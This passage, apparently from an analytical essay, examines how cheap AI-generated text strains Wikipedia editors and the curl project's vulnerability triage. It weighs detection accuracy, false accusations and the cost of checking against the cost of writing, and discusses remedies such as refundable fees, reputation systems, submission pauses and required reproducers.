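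In January 2026 *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, by Wiki Education, reported that Pangram had flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from its programmes, or 5.8%. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited invented sources, but more than two-thirds contained claims that the cited source didn't support. A program that checks only whether sources exist would have passed most of them. Both studies covered new articles, so they don't show how much AI text remains across Wikipedia after volunteers have cleaned up.

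The detector seems fairly unlikely to flag students' own writing. Wiki Education ran it on years of earlier coursework and got no flags on anything from before ChatGPT. But a student can still be wrongly blamed for text that is correctly flagged, because some flagged passages were AI text already in the article the student was editing.

Nobody has measured how often volunteers who judge text by its style accuse honest writers. In a post on *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were falsely accused over an article that was mostly their own work, and that formal complaints achieved nothing. This is one side of one dispute, but it shows the harm such an error can do. A deleted paragraph is easy to restore, but a volunteer who feels wronged may leave.

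### The price of writing and the price of checking

The table compares how long it takes to produce a text with how long it takes to check it. The curl figure is Stenberg's, and the others are rough assumptions, including ten minutes to find each source and read the relevant passage.

| Text | Time to produce with AI | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| False report to curl | a few minutes | 1.5–12 hours |
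| Wikipedia article with 20 citations | a few minutes | about 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The same article with a chatbot's remark left in | a few minutes | under a minute |

The quick-deletion rule helps with the case in the last row, but not with a tidy article whose sources are real but irrelevant. Under the cost rule from the section on proposals, many obscure articles wouldn't be worth three hours of checking, even though readers rely on them.

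Lower production costs also make it worthwhile for more people to send reports, even ones that are unlikely to be right. Suppose a chatbot report costs its sender $1 and a confirmed vulnerability earns curl's average reward of $1,150. Sending the report then pays if its chance of being right is better than about one in 1,000. In 2025, about one in 18 reports to curl was right.

### Fees, reputation and limits

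A refundable fee would change this calculation. Let *v* be the chance that the team confirms the report, *R* the reward, *w* the cost of writing it and *F* a fee that the sender gets back if the report is right. Sending it pays if

*v·R* > *w* + (1 − *v*)·*F*

With a $50 fee, *v* has to exceed about 4%. That would deter the wildest guesses, but deterring the average sender of 2025 would have taken a fee of almost $70. Stenberg also says that many senders sincerely believe they have found something, so they would expect their money back. He rejected a fee because international payments and refunds take work and some people with real finds would be excluded. Now that curl pays no reward, people would also have to risk money to help for free.

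Reputation systems fail for a similar reason. HackerOne lowers a user's score after a bad report, but this has little effect on someone who can open another account. Most people who report to curl are doing so for the first time, so accepting reports only from people with a good record would exclude most of the valid ones. Submission limits also depend on knowing who is submitting. STOC can limit researchers to five papers each because they submit under their own names.

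However, a project can limit everyone at once, as curl did by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg said the pause might be the project's best decision in a long while and saw virtually no downside for the maintainers. The pause would have been a worse decision if Tong had found her flaw in July and had to wait until August to report it.

### Required proof and automatic first checks

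Requiring proof is more promising because it moves work back to the sender. If a report must include a reproducer, a program that demonstrates the fault, someone with only a chatbot's guess has to write one that works, and most false claims will fail at that point. Stenberg already asks for reproducers. Software could run them before a maintainer reads the report, and reject or return any report whose reproducer does nothing.

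On Wikipedia, the nearest equivalent is a quotation from the source beside each claim. Software could search for the quotation wherever the full text is online, but models tend to favour freely available sources, while good human editors often cite books the software can't open. One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between claims and sources. Ellia Lebleu, who co-founded the volunteer group that cleans up AI text, told an interviewer that such tools also make mistakes.

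Even a perfect filter for false reports wouldn't solve curl's present problem. Stenberg wrote in May that reports were arriving more than once a day and that he spent nearly all his time on them. By late autumn, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Someone has to write and test a fix for each one, while a false report only has to be disproved. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws below its two highest severity levels in public, so that outsiders can help judge and repair them. It accepts the risk that attackers can read those reports too.
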